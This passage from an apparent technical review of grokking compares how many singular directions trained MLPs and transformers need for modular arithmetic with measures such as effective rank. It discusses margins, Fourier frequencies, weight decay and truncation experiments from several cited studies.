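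The solution in these networks lies in the strongest directions. Keeping only as many of them as the accuracy count preserved at least 99.26% of test accuracy on average, while random subspaces of the same dimension preserved 23% in the MLP and at most 12.5% in the transformer.

### How a growing margin lowers the accuracy count

A classifier predicts the class with the largest output. Its margin is the output for the right class minus the largest output for a wrong one. A deletion changes the prediction only if it removes more than the margin, so a larger margin can lower the accuracy count.

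As an example, suppose a network with two classes has a matrix with three singular directions, whose contributions to the outputs add up. Each of the two weaker directions adds 0.1 to the right output and subtracts 0.1 from the wrong one, both early and late in training. Only the strongest direction's contribution changes. The table gives the outputs for a typical test input.

| Directions kept | Early: right, wrong | Late: right, wrong |
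|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.70, 0.30 |

Early in training, deleting even the weakest direction makes the prediction wrong, so the accuracy count is 3. Later, the strongest direction alone is enough for a correct prediction, so the accuracy count is 1. The output count stays at 3 because deleting the weakest direction still changes the outputs by 16%, compared with 20% early in training.

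The margin has this effect only if it grows faster than the contributions of the weak directions. Doubling every output would double both the margin and what each deletion removes, so the accuracy count would stay the same.

### The MLP still depends on nearly all its directions

This happened in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, which groks at about step 12,600. The next table tracks its first weight matrix, which has 128 directions.

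| Step | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 115.8 |
| 12,500 | 0.105 | 110 | – | 115.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104.0 |

Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the accuracy count fell from 110 to 65, while the margin more than quadrupled. The output count at step 20,000 was the same as before the onset, and close to the 116 of an untrained network and the 123 of networks trained on random labels. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this and conclude that the network had found a solution with about half as many directions.

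After step 20,000, the accuracy count rose again while effective rank fell. The hidden units square their inputs, which explains how both could happen. Let t be the part of a unit's input that comes from the top 65 directions and r the part that comes from the other 63. The unit computes

(t + r)² = t² + 2tr + r²

Deleting the weak directions removes 2tr + r². The 2tr term grows as the strong directions grow, even if r stays the same. Mehendale and Chopra found that the effect of 2tr on the outputs nearly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the margin grew by 30%. Keeping only the top 65 directions gave 99% test accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at step 100,000. The growth of the strong directions therefore both lowered effective rank and made the weak directions more important.

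### The transformer really does narrow

In the transformer, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% also falls. Three thousand steps before grokking began, it was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix. The table shows averages over the 29 runs that grokked, along with the run that had the same weight decay but never grokked.

| Matrix | 500 steps before onset | 3,000 steps after onset | Run that never grokked, at the end |
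|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 19.9 | 8.6 | 23 |
| First feed-forward | 18.3 | 13.8 | 26 |
| Second feed-forward | 16.7 | 9.0 | 49 |
| Unembedding | 24.2 | 8.9 | 55 |

The margin cannot explain this fall, because the output count does not depend on which output is largest. The narrowing, which Mehendale and Chopra call "subspace crystallization", was slower in the seven runs that never grokked, and their counts ended two to nine times higher than those of the grokked runs.

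For the first feed-forward matrix, the output count had completed half of its fall about 860 steps before the onset, while effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after it. Weight decay may account for much of this gap of about 1,760 steps. Over that time, it shrinks a direction that gradient updates no longer sustain to 17% of its strength. The direction may then be too weak to affect the outputs much, but effective rank still counts it.

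The surplus directions probably belonged to the memorized solution. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, divided grokking into memorization, the formation of a general mechanism, and a "cleanup" in which weight decay removes the memorizing components. To detect the cleanup, they deleted the general mechanism from the network's outputs and measured the training loss, which rises as the network loses its memorized answers. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, this loss had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before the onset, close to when the output counts of three of the four matrices had completed half their fall.

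### Why about eight directions are enough

The general mechanism treats addition as rotation around a circle. Nanda and colleagues worked it out for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The middle layers combine two such points into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output for a candidate answer c is then

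cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is largest when c is the right answer. The right-hand side has two products, so each frequency needs two directions. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, and ten directions reproduced the map from its feed-forward units to its outputs with an error below 0.55% of the map's norm.

A single frequency could give the right answer with only two directions, but the margin would be tiny. The right answer would score 1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Which wrong answer scores highest depends on the frequency, so combining several frequencies widens the margin, but each one uses two directions.

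In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, about four frequencies accounted for 90% of the embedding's Fourier power (the sum of its squared wave strengths). That predicts about eight directions, which is close to the accuracy counts of 7.7 to 8.8 for the embedding, second feed-forward and unembedding matrices. The count for the first feed-forward matrix was 13, which the number of frequencies does not explain.

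*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the same pattern in the output layer of a different architecture, a recurrent network trained on modular addition. The layer has six frequencies and a rank of 12. The network could still compute the right answer after losing one frequency, so counting only the directions needed for accuracy can leave out directions that the network normally uses. In the earlier layers, individual singular directions did not correspond clearly to individual frequencies.

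The MLP does not save directions in this way. Its first matrix takes the two numbers as separate inputs, so each frequency needs four directions. The network spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, which would take up to 192 directions, more than the matrix has. The loss also matters, because the target under squared error is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, and this pattern contains all the frequencies equally. Omitting even one frequency changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% tolerance.

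With cross-entropy, which does not require particular output values, the MLP's output count did fall to between 70 and 81, but it was still about 120 just after the onset. Raising the weight decay to match the transformer's rate of shrinkage left the final count at 118. Mehendale and Chopra therefore attribute the difference between the two networks mainly to architecture.

### Deleting directions from every matrix at once

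Errors from truncating several matrices can compound from layer to layer, so the number of directions that is enough when one matrix is truncated may be too few when the others are truncated too. Yunis and colleagues avoided this problem by pruning nearly every matrix at once. Their networks performed well with only the stronger half of the directions but not with only the weaker half. However, half of a large matrix's directions can still be hundreds, and they did not test how many of those the networks needed.

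Weak directions can also matter in language models. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that deleting the smallest singular values of pretrained transformers raised perplexity. Deleting them after fine-tuning for a specific task did much more damage. In some matrices of BERT and Pythia, the smallest singular values lay below the band expected from noise, and their input directions overlapped strongly with the main directions of the layer's inputs. In Pythia, this overlap appeared only late in pretraining. A threshold at the upper edge of the noise band would miss these directions.

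*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) makes the strongest claim that weak directions matter. Xu trained transformers with LayerNorm on three modular operations at once, using three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay. After the networks had grokked, Xu truncated the change in every shared weight matrix since initialization and added the initial weights back. Keeping 50 directions per matrix preserved about 88% of the sum of squared singular values, but accuracy was at chance. Accuracy recovered only with at least 80 to 100 directions. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar result for networks trained on two operations, where 64 directions gave chance accuracy and all 128 gave over 99%.

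Xu concludes that weak directions can be essential when many matrices work together. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* accepts this and points out that the effective rank can still be low.

This conclusion is weaker because Xu's test truncates the change in the weights instead of the weights themselves. In Xu's smallest model, weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to less than a millionth of their original size by the time of grokking. The change is the trained matrix minus the initial one, so it then has high rank even if the trained matrix has only a few directions, as in the earlier example with four learned directions. Truncating the change discards part of the subtracted initial matrix, so adding the whole initial matrix back restores random weights that training had removed.

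Xu's measurements fit this explanation:

- The change needed about half its directions to hold 90% of the sum of squares, and 77–80% of them to hold 99%. A square matrix of random numbers would need 51% and 77%.
- Stronger weight decay barely altered this spectrum but made truncation more harmful. In the smallest model, accuracy with 64 directions fell from 67% at a decay of 0.1 to 3.5% at 1.0. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, which the restored random weights would disturb more.
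- Xu could rebuild the networks with over 90% of their accuracy from only five directions in the space of all the weights together. Removing the initial weights is a single direction in that space, although it has full rank within each matrix.

Truncating the trained matrices themselves would show whether a lower measured rank means the network uses fewer directions. Mehendale and Chopra did this and found that 8 to 13 directions were enough in each of the four main matrices. However, they truncated one matrix at a time, and their networks learned a single operation and had no LayerNorm. Neither experiment shows how many directions a grokked transformer needs when all its trained matrices are truncated at once.

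### What a low rank implies about function

If the inputs to a layer have uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the strongest direction carries a share of the output variance equal to 1 divided by the stable rank. At a stable rank of 2, that share is half. Real inputs are usually correlated, and later layers can amplify the weaker directions, so a low stable rank does not imply that the network's answers depend mainly on the strongest direction.

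Effective rank has no fixed relation to the number of directions a network needs. The table compares effective rank with both counts at the end of training, for the first matrix of the MLP and the first feed-forward matrix of the transformer.

| Network | Effective rank | Accuracy count | Output count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, squared error | 104 | 89 | 127 |
| MLP, cross-entropy, decay 0.01 | 71 | 48 | 70 |
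| MLP, cross-entropy, decay 0.1 | 116 | 70 | 118 |
| Transformer | about 30 | 13 | 13 |

Effective rank is nearly equal to the number of outputs in the cross-entropy MLPs, too low in the squared-error MLP, and more than twice the number of outputs in the transformer. Stable rank would be far more misleading for the squared-error MLP, where it ends at about 24.

The number of directions a network needs can also grow after it has generalized. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies transformers trained on addition modulo 53. As the networks grokked, they formed small subspaces that were necessary and sufficient for the right answers. These subspaces then expanded when training continued with weight decay, and stayed more compact without it. Weight decay usually lowers the rank of the weights, but it can therefore increase the number of directions the solution occupies.

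A fall in effective rank is better evidence of a simpler solution when the weak singular values shrink than when the strong ones grow. In the transformer, weight decay removed directions that had largely stopped affecting the outputs. In the squared-error MLP, the weak directions kept their strength, and the network depended on them more as its effective rank fell.
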